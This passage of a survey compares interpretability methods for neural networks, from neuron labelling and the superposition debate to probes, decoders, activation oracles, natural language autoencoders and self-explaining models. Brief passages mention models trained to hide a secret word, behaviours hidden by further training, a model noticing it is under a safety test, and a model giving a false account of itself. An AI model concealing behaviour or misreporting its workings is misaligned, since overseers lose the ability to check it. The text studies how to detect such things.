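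Current labels can be just as hard to judge. Neuronpedia labels one feature of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, "James Haley or names like James+last name". A small Google model wrote the label. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't explain what Qwen3-32B uses the feature for.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore looks at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, is active for a question about password cracking and another about the Bible. The inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" both times, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic label for what activates this neuron didn't include "John".

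By 2026, AI agents could do more of this checking. (An agent here is a language model that can run experiments and use the results to decide what to try next.) Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used agents to describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer Alibaba model. Their employer, Goodfire, is a company that specialises in interpretability. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

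- Another model used each description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- They switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back the activations that its description predicted. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The test covered only strong activations.
- A model wrote new text from the description, and the text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

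These results are much better than OpenAI's, and the third test is impressive because it required new examples. The first test is easier than it sounds. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 100, and the judge misclassifies 5% of both active and inactive passages. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out 495. A description could therefore do well in the test and still poorly predict when the neuron is active in ordinary use.

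### Joining the parts together

Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand an attribution graph, even for a prompt of tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. If each prompt takes three hours and one in four succeeds, a satisfactory explanation takes about 12 hours of work, and a thousand would take about six working years.

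Better labels would reduce these hours, but people would still have to decide which parts belong together and whether the resulting explanation is true. Even a single fact can involve many parts. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of the neurons involved represented something related to that fact.

Small error rates also add up. Suppose 97% of labels are right and an explanation uses 30 of them. If the errors are independent, there is a 60% chance that at least one label is wrong. But the errors may not be independent, because a wrong label may clash with what the neighbouring neurons do. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, in which each piece or answer limits what the others can be. He therefore thinks explaining a whole network might be easier than explaining only the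 parts people care about most. This is a guess, because nobody has explained a whole language model.

### Superposition

For years, most researchers thought that labelling neurons one by one was hopeless because of superposition, which would let a network store more concepts than it has neurons. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. For example, two units can store three concepts:

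| Concept present | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 |
| tax law | 0 | 1 |
| rain | 1 | 1 |

Later units can recover all three:

```
cat      =  ReLU(u1 - u2)
tax law  =  ReLU(u2 - u1)
rain     =  ReLU(u1 + u2 - 1)
```

Each formula gives 1 for its own concept and 0 for the other two. But if a text is about both cats and tax law, u1 and u2 are both 1, and the network wrongly detects rain. If such texts are rare enough, the benefit of saving space outweighs the harm from these mistakes.

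The label for u1 would have to be "cat or rain", and the network could just as well have paired cats with tax law. If real networks store concepts in this way, the meaning of a single neuron is partly arbitrary. In that case, researchers must first separate the concepts, which sparse autoencoders are designed to do.

A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is polysemantic. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this from superposition. Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic because there are more concepts than neurons, but a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. The network may have trained badly, or the observer may have missed what the neuron's inputs have in common.

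Some researchers doubted superposition well before Cammarata did. In a comment on the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* by ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, Lucius Bushnaq imagined a network that draws animals using fifty quantities, such as furriness and tail length. A sparse autoencoder might find a "giraffe" feature, although the part that does the drawing uses only the fifty quantities. The feature would reflect a pattern in the data that the network never uses as a unit. nostalgebraist replied that a language model is different because it can do a huge number of tasks but does roughly one at a time, so features that are usually inactive describe it more naturally.

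### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. He had helped to produce that evidence as a co-author of a well-known 2020 paper about InceptionV1, an image classifier in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He had also started OpenAI's labelling project.

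Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. The Hindustan Times adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. Unlike "cat or car", "V shape" predicts these extra cases. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he noticed the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the network. It also reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

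The 2020 paper also described a car feature that seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, which was the original example of superposition in a circuit. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons, so it can't be storing the car feature. He knows of no other published circuit that would serve as an example.

Instead of superposition, he proposes recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated.

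He supports this by retraining InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were readable before the improvements, but 99% to 100% were afterwards, with the same network size and training data. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. In the smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, but did not combine unrelated concepts. This is probably his best evidence, because superposition should cause more mixing when there are fewer neurons. But it comes from one family of image classifiers, and language models have to represent far more.

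Other work suggests that concepts don't share neurons at random. *Signal in the Noise*, a 2026 paper, studied seemingly unrelated concepts that interfere with one another inside language models. Changes based on patterns shared by two small models had predictable effects on much larger ones. A random arrangement would probably differ from one model to the next. However, the result doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning.

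### From 2% to 90%

The figures for language models attracted the most attention. In 2023, Cammarata's OpenAI project counted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL as interpretable by its most generous measure. According to the Hindustan Times, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

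A pole is one end of a neuron's range of activations. Neurons in newer models can have negative as well as positive activations, and a neuron may mean one thing when strongly positive and another when strongly negative. Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and many of those would have a different job at each.

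The definition of an interpretable neuron matters much more to the GPT-2 XL figure than chance does, since a sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. The 2023 project relied on automatic labels and their scores, while the new figure depends on a judgment about whether a neuron has one main meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi praises the work but rejects the idea that interpretability has jumped from 1.7% to 90% on the same measure.

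Cammarata acknowledges the percentages depend on where he sets the thresholds. Weak activations tend to add related meanings. For example, a neuron for the Titanic is weakly active in stories about other voyages and in texts about steam engines. He thinks no single score is very important and says he included one mainly because early readers wanted a rough number.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that this definition of a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he does not think the work significantly changes the overall picture.

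The example network shows why it is hard to settle how many meanings a unit has. Suppose x1 means "cat" and x2 means "car". The unit h1 is then active for both cats and cars, and one observer might list these as two unrelated meanings. Another might say that h1 has a single meaning, which is how many of the two are present. The second description is better because it predicts that h1 will be 2 when both are present. But a vague enough description can cover almost any list of inputs, so a low number of meanings is informative only if the descriptions make accurate predictions.

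Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were right. According to the Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In the newspaper's deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. The same thing happens on a small scale in XOR, where the effect of x1 depends on whether x2 is on.

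### Checks on the claim

The technical paper that Cammarata promised, which he wrote with four others, appeared on 10 November 2026. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons they studied had either a single group of related functions or one group that was far more important than the others. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so their conclusion is more cautious than the essay's title.

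Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts. In their other main result, Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. The model depends most on its strong activations, which helps because descriptions predict those best. But the loss can rise little on average and still rise a lot on rare inputs, just as the faulty copy of the example network did well when x1 and x2 were seldom on together.

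These are one company's figures for one model. An independent group, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose:

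| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Reading the 286,000 labels for a single token at one a second would take more than three days. Explaining one behaviour requires far fewer labels, but somebody has to choose which ones.

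inneratom-ai also point out that Goodfire left one always-active expert out of its calculation. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. Despite the title of their post, they haven't tested whether the neurons are readable. They plan to test the 90% claim next. The post is their first on the forum LessWrong, and nobody has formally reviewed it.

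Shone and Dunlap, who did their work in an Anthropic fellowship programme, give some outside support to Cammarata's view that arbitrary mixtures are rare. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's because it concerns only what neurons add to the output.

The choice of text could affect all of these results. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, wants the methods tested on nonsense, on patterns a model must learn within the prompt, and on prompts designed to defeat its safety training. People often most need explanations for unusual inputs, where labels from ordinary text may be least reliable.

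### Whether a complete account is necessary

Google DeepMind had already lowered its ambitions in 2025. In March it announced a lower priority for some mechanistic interpretability research, mainly on sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than simpler tools at tasks such as recognising harmful requests. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes the announcement as applying to the whole field and treats it as a sign that the field had failed. In December, Nanda's team described its new approach as pragmatic. Instead of aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks, the team would pick a concrete safety problem, try simple methods first, and judge progress by results on measurable tasks.

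Others wanted to keep the larger goal. A month after the March announcement, Amodei argued for more work on interpretability, and according to Hendrycks and Hiscott, he expected something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Cammarata gives a different reply to the pragmatic view in his essay. He thinks "deception" is a useful starting point, but the behaviour probably consists of smaller parts that researchers will miss if they look only for deception as a whole.

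The pragmatic approach has the advantage that researchers can tell whether it works. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for practical tasks, without needing a full explanation of the network. The neurons usually recognised harmful text better than a keyword search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at changing a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model.

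### Verdict on scale and interference

The 2022 verdict on scale is now wrong if scaling means applying the method to larger networks. Programs can find and label parts in models with tens of billions of parameters, and teams can reuse the same tools on new open models. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but the November paper's main results come from the much smaller Qwen model.

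The evidence that reverse-engineering can scale to more behaviours is mixed. Each new behaviour used to require its own research project. Much of the work is now computation, but in the best available figures, from 2025, people still spent a few hours on each prompt and succeeded on about one in four. Agents have probably reduced the hours since then, but the published tests mostly measure whether agents can describe single neurons, not whether they can explain a behaviour correctly without human help.

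No evidence shows that reverse-engineering can scale to a complete account of a network. In the comments on the 2023 dialogue, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wrote that even for pieces of a model's behaviour, explanations with few parts did not recover 99% of its performance. The newer results are better for single neurons, but they leave out weak activations and some of the damage from removing strong ones. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has suggested that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", as Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* recounts. A partial account can be enough to explain how a model completes a certain kind of sentence, but not to prove that the model contains no dangerous plan.

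Reverse-engineering interferes very little with the network because researchers run their interventions on a copy, which leaves the version people use unchanged and just as accurate. Explaining a network while it is in use takes extra computation, especially with a sparse autoencoder much larger than the layer it is applied to. Explanations based on neurons take less because the network already computes their activations, and a user only needs to look up the neurons' labels.

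## Training a decoder or a self-model

Looking up neuron labels takes little computation, but somebody still has to turn the list of labels into an answer. A decoder is a second model that learns to produce the answer directly. Researchers collect examples of a network's internal state, pair each with a description that people understand, and train the decoder to produce the description from the state.

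According to the 2022 account, decoders meet four of the five criteria, more than any other existing method. They are grounded because they learn from descriptions in familiar terms, and flexible because the output can be a label, a graph or a sentence. They scale because training replaces human labour. They also interfere very little, since a decoder can run alongside the network and developers can stop its training from changing the network's weights. They do not meet the faithfulness criterion. Roy and colleagues object that a decoder shows which information is present in the internal state, but the network may not use that information.

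### Present but unused

In the example network, a probe that copies h3 reads x3 correctly for all eight inputs, even though h3 has no effect on the output y. A probe that reads "x1 and x2 are both on" from h2 would also always be right, and h2 does affect y. Accuracy therefore can't show which information the network uses.

A probe can also succeed by computing the answer itself. For example, a probe with its own hidden layer, attached to the raw inputs x1 and x2, can learn to output XOR although the network hasn't computed anything yet. Someone who trusted the probe's accuracy would conclude that the inputs already represent XOR.

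### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this second problem. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always have tag 17. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

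A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because it was much better at memorising the random tags. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

The check can also change a conclusion about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer only because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

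*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks, which is that a network's representations can't contain random tags, so the probe must have learned them by itself. The random tags depend only on the word, and a language model's representation usually identifies the word. The paper's own kind of probe scored 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

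Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and its probes do better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

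None of this addresses the first problem. h3 does nothing, yet the probe on it would pass easily, because a single weight can memorise very little.

### Removing the information

Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by deleting it and seeing whether performance suffers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe to read a property from the activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a probe could do no better than guess the most common label. Then they ran the rest of the model on the altered activations.

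In the example network, deleting x3 changes none of the outputs. Deleting "both are on" takes two rounds. The first probe might use h2, but h1 is 2 exactly when both inputs are on, so after h2 is deleted, a second probe can read the property from h1. With h1 deleted as well, the output is always 0, which is right for only four of the eight inputs. This shows that the deleted units matter, but h1 also carried "at least one is on", so we can't attribute all the errors to the loss of "both are on".

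Elazar and colleagues used two controls for such side effects. They deleted the same number of random directions. They also gave the model back the true value of the property and retrained its final step, to see whether performance returned. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because in this test it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Accuracy of the probe | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
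|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Beginnings of phrases | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could find the beginnings of phrases 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, yet BERT did very slightly better after this information was deleted. Across the study's six properties, the probe's accuracy was not clearly related to how much deleting a property reduced BERT's performance.

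Even so, BERT may use phrase boundaries. The deletion came at the last layer, and the model may have used them earlier. Deleting information about where phrases begin also lowered BERT's accuracy at filling in missing words, the task it was trained on, from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than deleting random directions did. The method removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers sometimes recovered a property that Elazar and colleagues had deleted from an earlier one.

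### From a decoder to a self-model

Amnesic probing can show that a network depends on a kind of information, but it doesn't make any particular report from a decoder trustworthy. If the decoder outputs "both are on", a user still can't edit those words to see how the network's behavior changes.

Roy and colleagues wanted a report that users could test in this way. For this to work, a change in the report has to cause a change in the network, and the most direct way to do that is to feed the report back in as an input.

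This isn't enough, as the example network's written note can show. Let the note n be 1 for "exactly one on" and 0 otherwise, and let the output draw on both the note and the hidden units:

```
y  =  a*(h1 - 2*h2) + b*n
```

The note always equals h1 − 2·h2, so any a and b that add up to 1 give the right output for all eight inputs. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 does not use the note at all, and ordinary training does not penalize this choice.

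Suppose we set h1 and h2 to 0 in some training runs, after the network has written the note. In those runs y = b·n, which is right only if b = 1. The ordinary runs still require a + b = 1, so a must be 0. If someone then overwrites the note with 1 at (1, 1, 1), the output changes from 0 to 1.

Causal Self-Talk, the 2022 method, does the same with an agent that acts over many steps. The agent has a memory, which it updates at each step from what it observes, and a decoder turns the memory into a message. Feeding the message back adds it to the next update, but the agent can ignore it because it repeats what the memory holds. During training, Causal Self-Talk therefore sometimes replaces the memory with an earlier one and keeps the current message:

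```
ordinary update:   new memory = f(observation, message, current memory)
reset update:      new memory = f(observation, message, earlier memory)
```

Anything the agent has learned since the earlier moment can now reach it only through the message. The method still needs a target that defines success after a reset, and Roy and colleagues tried three:

- With reward as the target, the resets happen while the agent is playing, with a 3% chance at each step. The agent carries on with the old memory and the current message, and ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns more reward.
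- With memory reconstruction, training uses recordings of past play. The loss is the squared difference between the memory after a reset update and the memory the agent really had.
- Policy distillation also uses recordings, but it compares behaviour. The loss measures how far the agent's probabilities for its next actions, after a reset, differ from those it really had at the same moments.

### The duck experiment in full

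The duck-finding agent played a game called DaxDucks, in a simulated building with a middle room and four outer rooms whose walls have different colours. Each outer room contains a duck. The ducks look identical, but each has one of four nonsense tags, such as "gavagai". The agent starts in the middle with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai", and can read a tag only by entering the room and looking at the duck. Touching any duck ends the trial, and the agent gets a reward if it was the right one. The tags usually stay in place between trials but have a 10% chance of being shuffled, so a successful agent has to remember where they were and notice when they have moved.

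The agent's messages were either one-hot or in language. A one-hot message had four entries, one for each tag, and each entry identified a room. A language message was a sentence that gave only the room of the requested tag. In both cases, the decoder learned from the true locations of the ducks.

Ordinary decoders, decoders with feedback and Causal Self-Talk had about the same correlational faithfulness, but their causal faithfulness differed. Because there are four rooms, an agent that ignores a false message will still enter the named room about a quarter of the time. Decoders with feedback barely beat this chance rate, while all three kinds of Causal Self-Talk did far better with one-hot messages.

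The results were weaker with sentences. Training by reward still worked best and policy distillation worked moderately well, but memory reconstruction either disrupted the agent's learning or had no useful effect. Roy and colleagues suggest that sentences did worse because each covered only one tag.

The researchers also tried to steer the agent by giving it true information. They shuffled the ducks before every trial, which made the agent's memory useless, and wrote the new locations into the message. Agents trained with Causal Self-Talk could use these messages to find the right duck, so the self-model could also be used to control the agent.

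### How much the ducks can prove

The experiment used one simple game, which all the agents learned to play about equally well, so it couldn't reveal much loss of performance. The messages covered only the ducks' locations. A full answer to "Why did you do that?" might also need the agent's goals and plans, which Roy and colleagues leave for later work. The training also required the true location of every duck. A game can supply this easily, but few real tasks come with a list of everything an agent ought to know.

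A more serious limit is that every reset went back to the start of the episode, in the tests as well as in training. The message therefore had to contain everything the agent needed, which is feasible for four ducks but not for a complicated job. It also means that the tests measured how an agent with an empty memory responds to a message, when in normal use its memory is full. Here is a version of the example network that would pass such a test without relying on its note:

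```
y  =  h1 - 2*h2 + ReLU(n - h1)
```

The network gives the right output for all eight inputs. If we set h1 and h2 to 0, the output equals the note, so the network looks faithful. But the note affects the output only when h1 and h2 are 0. If we overwrite the note at (1, 1, 1) and leave the hidden units alone, the last term is ReLU(1 − 2) = 0 and the output doesn't change.

The duck experiment can't rule out that the agent worked in the same way. Roy and colleagues propose resetting to more recent memories, so the agent has to combine a message with what it already remembers. That would be a much more convincing test.

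### Decoders that answer questions

Later work on decoders has concentrated on language models, and its most obvious advance is flexibility. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders that take questions about activations and answer in ordinary sentences. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. The researchers insert activations from the original model at marked places in the copy's prompt and add a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training on about a million examples took 10 hours on one powerful graphics processor.

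A decoder of this kind may reconstruct the text that the model was reading and answer from that, which reveals nothing about the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that for some tasks, descriptions of activations contained only information that the decoder could have got from the input text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists this problem as a reason such decoders are hard to evaluate.

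Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested their oracles on facts that weren't in the text. Some of the models had been given extra training to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. Other models had learned facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods and sports. Given only a person's name, the oracles got 14% of these facts right in open models and 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5.

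They scored each answer against the planted fact. They did not test causal faithfulness, since nobody changed an answer to see whether the model's behaviour changed accordingly. The secret word must influence the hints, but the oracle may have read it from activations that don't affect them. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't allow researchers to check a hypothesis with targeted interventions. They also warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty.

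### Turning the sentence back into an activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Anthropic that came closer to a causal test. One part of the system turns an activation into a short text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards both parts when the second activation is close to the first, so nobody has to supply the right description. The evaluated versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

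Because text can be converted back into activations, researchers can edit an explanation and apply the change to the model. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had to write a second line that rhymed. Before it began the second line, the text decoded from the end of the first already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text. They converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added change was large enough, the second line usually ended in "mouse" or "house", though the researchers put the overall success rate at roughly 50% and some of the lines were odd.

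This is a causal test, but it is weaker than the one with the ducks. Claude never reads the decoded text in normal use, so the text affects its behaviour only when a researcher supplies the link. Pushing a model towards mice might also make it write "mouse" whether or not it had planned to write "rabbit". A useful control would be to make the same edit to the explanation of an unrelated text and see whether the resulting push works just as well. *VERS* (2026) steers a small reasoning model with edited explanations and includes a related control, a push computed without any decoded text.

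The system can also get a perfect score with explanations that tell a reader nothing. The hidden units of the example network take six different combinations of values. If the first part wrote the name of a different fruit for each combination, the second part could learn the code and recover every activation exactly.

To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on summaries that Claude has written. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much depends on those summaries by training one system on normal summaries and another on summaries that Claude deliberately made false. After full training, the first system recovered 70% of the variation in the activations and the second recovered 68%. But a Claude model judged 7.6% of the first system's claims to be plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. Even the false summaries usually quoted the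 last word of the text correctly, and that word may be most of what the second part of the system needs.

These experiments used a small, older model. The larger system for Opus 4.6 did better, with 64% of its claims about general themes judged plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar result from Slava Chalnev, who invented the method independently. His explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear probes classified the same activations better, so an explanation can evidently identify an activation without describing it well.

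Fraser-Taliente and colleagues know about the false claims and advise readers to look for themes that recur over several words. They also changed what the model reads and checked how the explanation changed. For example, when they made a safety test look more realistic, the decoded text less often mentioned being tested. This is good evidence that the explanations track something in the model, but it doesn't show that it affects the model's behavior. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, recovered the secret word from most of their test models by decoding the difference between each model and its original. Like the tests of activation oracles, this test compares the text with a planted fact.

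### Models trained to explain their own computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the results of interventions rather than on summaries or planted facts. In one task, they ran Qwen3-8B on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. They then trained a copy of the model to predict these results. In another task, the copy had to predict whether and how removing a hint such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question would change the answer.

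| Model that predicts Qwen3-8B | Replaced activations | Removed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

(A prediction counts as right only if it gives both whether the answer changes and what it becomes.)

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to themselves, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can. Their results suggest that much of this advantage comes from similarity between the explaining model and the model being explained. The older Llama 3 8B described features inside Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself did, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse on most measures.

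These explanations make causal claims. "The answer would change to Italy" is a prediction about an intervention that anyone with access to the model can carry out. This is close to the causal model that Roy and colleagues call the gold standard, and no decoder of planted facts offers it. But Li and colleagues did not test causal faithfulness in the 2022 sense, and their design rules it out. They keep the model under study fixed and train only the copy, so the model under study never receives the explanation, and overwriting the explanation would not affect it. Training also alters the copy, so it is no longer quite the model it describes.

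### Introspective interpretability

Belinda Li, who led that study, proposes a broader programme in the blog post *Introspective Interpretability* (2026). She wants ordinary users to be able to ask a model why it did something and get a true answer. She calls a model introspective if its descriptions of itself are accurate, it can describe itself better than an equally well-equipped outside model could, and its descriptions and behaviour causally affect each other.

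Her example is a model that diagnoses patients and gives too much weight to the user's suggestions. If developers train it to stop, its description of itself should change to match. Training the model to state "I ignore user suggestions" should also make it ignore them. This second kind of training is the language-model counterpart of overwriting the agent's message about the ducks.

The post proposes this link but doesn't test it. The proposal is risky because, if the link is missing, training a model to make that statement produces a model that gives a false account of itself. Li mentions that Samuel Marks, who also worked on activation oracles and the autoencoders, objected that further training might break whatever mechanism lets a model describe itself. She partly agrees and no longer considers it essential that the link survive every kind of training. A model also changes while it learns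 to explain itself, so the explanations it is learning from gradually go out of date, and developers would have to keep repeating the experiments that produced them.

### Verdict on decoders and self-models

Decoders have become much more flexible since 2022, and a user can now use one to ask questions about a language model's activations without knowing anything about neurons. Decoders still interfere very little with the model. Their grounding has a new weakness, though, because their answers can be fluent and easy to understand even when most of the details are false. A probe with one fixed label is less informative, but its errors are easier to count.

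The 2022 objection to their faithfulness also still applies. Amnesic probing and edited explanations can test whether a network uses what a decoder reports, but these are extra experiments that a good score on planted facts can't replace.

Because the network itself has to learn to depend on its report, self-models have a stronger claim to causal faithfulness than decoders, but they also interfere more with the network. The direct evidence for them still comes from an agent that looks for ducks. In the language-model studies described here, the report either affects behaviour through an outside intervention, as with the edited rhyme, or does not affect it at all. To build a self-model for a language model, a developer would therefore have to train the model to depend on its report, then test that dependence without erasing the model's other sources of information.

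## Choosing an approach

No approach meets all five criteria for every network, so anyone choosing one has to decide which criteria matter most. In the table below, each arrow points from the 2022 verdict to the one that the evidence supports in late 2026.

| Approach | Grounded | Flexible | Minimally interfering | Scalable | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network left unexplained | no → no | no → no | yes → yes | yes → yes | yes → yes |
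| Attribution | partly → if the inputs have clear names | no → barely | yes → yes | mostly → if it needs few runs | some methods fail → only for the comparison made |
| Built-in structure | yes → if the labels are good | limited → limited | no → no, but the cost varies | limited → yes, with automatic labels | yes → if nothing leaks |
| Reverse-engineering | hardly → partly | hardly → barely | yes → yes | no → for parts, not whole networks | at best → for narrow, tested claims |
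| Decoder | yes → readable, but often wrong in detail | yes → yes | yes → yes | yes → yes | no → not without further tests |
| Self-model | yes → in one game | yes → largely untested | mostly → needs extra training | yes → untested on large networks | yes → in one game |

Roy and colleagues printed no such table, so the entries before the arrows simplify their prose. They never say whether attributions are grounded, and "Partly" is an inference from their complaint that people interpret attributions subjectively. The first row describes a network's own numbers, not the reasoning that a language model writes out, which is much easier to read but may not be faithful.

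### Is the trade-off necessary?

In the 2022 verdicts, each of the older approaches meets some criteria by giving up others. Decoders come closest to meeting all five and fail only on faithfulness.

Roy and colleagues describe tensions between the criteria, but they don't prove that meeting all five is impossible. They present their own proposal, the self-model, as a less extreme compromise, so they assume that the tensions are manageable. They admit that a self-model interferes with the network more than a decoder does, and suggest limiting the interference by training only the part of the network that reads the messages.

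Developments since 2022 also suggest that the trade-off is not fixed. Automatic labelling made reverse-engineering both more scalable and better grounded without changing the networks being studied. However, designers who used automatic labels to build concepts into a network gave up some grounding, because these labels are less reliable than a radiologist's.

Some conflict between completeness and readability may be unavoidable. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that some trained networks have no short description, then any explanation a person can read will leave out part of what such a network does. Barez and colleagues similarly think that turning a neural network into a causal model people can understand always loses information, and that nobody knows how much. The impossibility theorems for attribution apply only to particular kinds of scores, not to the five criteria. The table is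 therefore a survey of cases, and a new method could change it.

### A procedure

These steps turn the table into a choice:

1. Write down the question and who is asking it.
2. Mark the criteria that this person can't do without.
3. Strike out every approach that fails one of them.
4. Take the cheapest approach left, counting human hours, computation and lost accuracy.
5. Before looking at any explanation, decide which intervention would show it to be false, and what result would count.

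If no approach is left, the person can ask a narrower question, accept a weaker answer, or decide not to use a neural network for the task.

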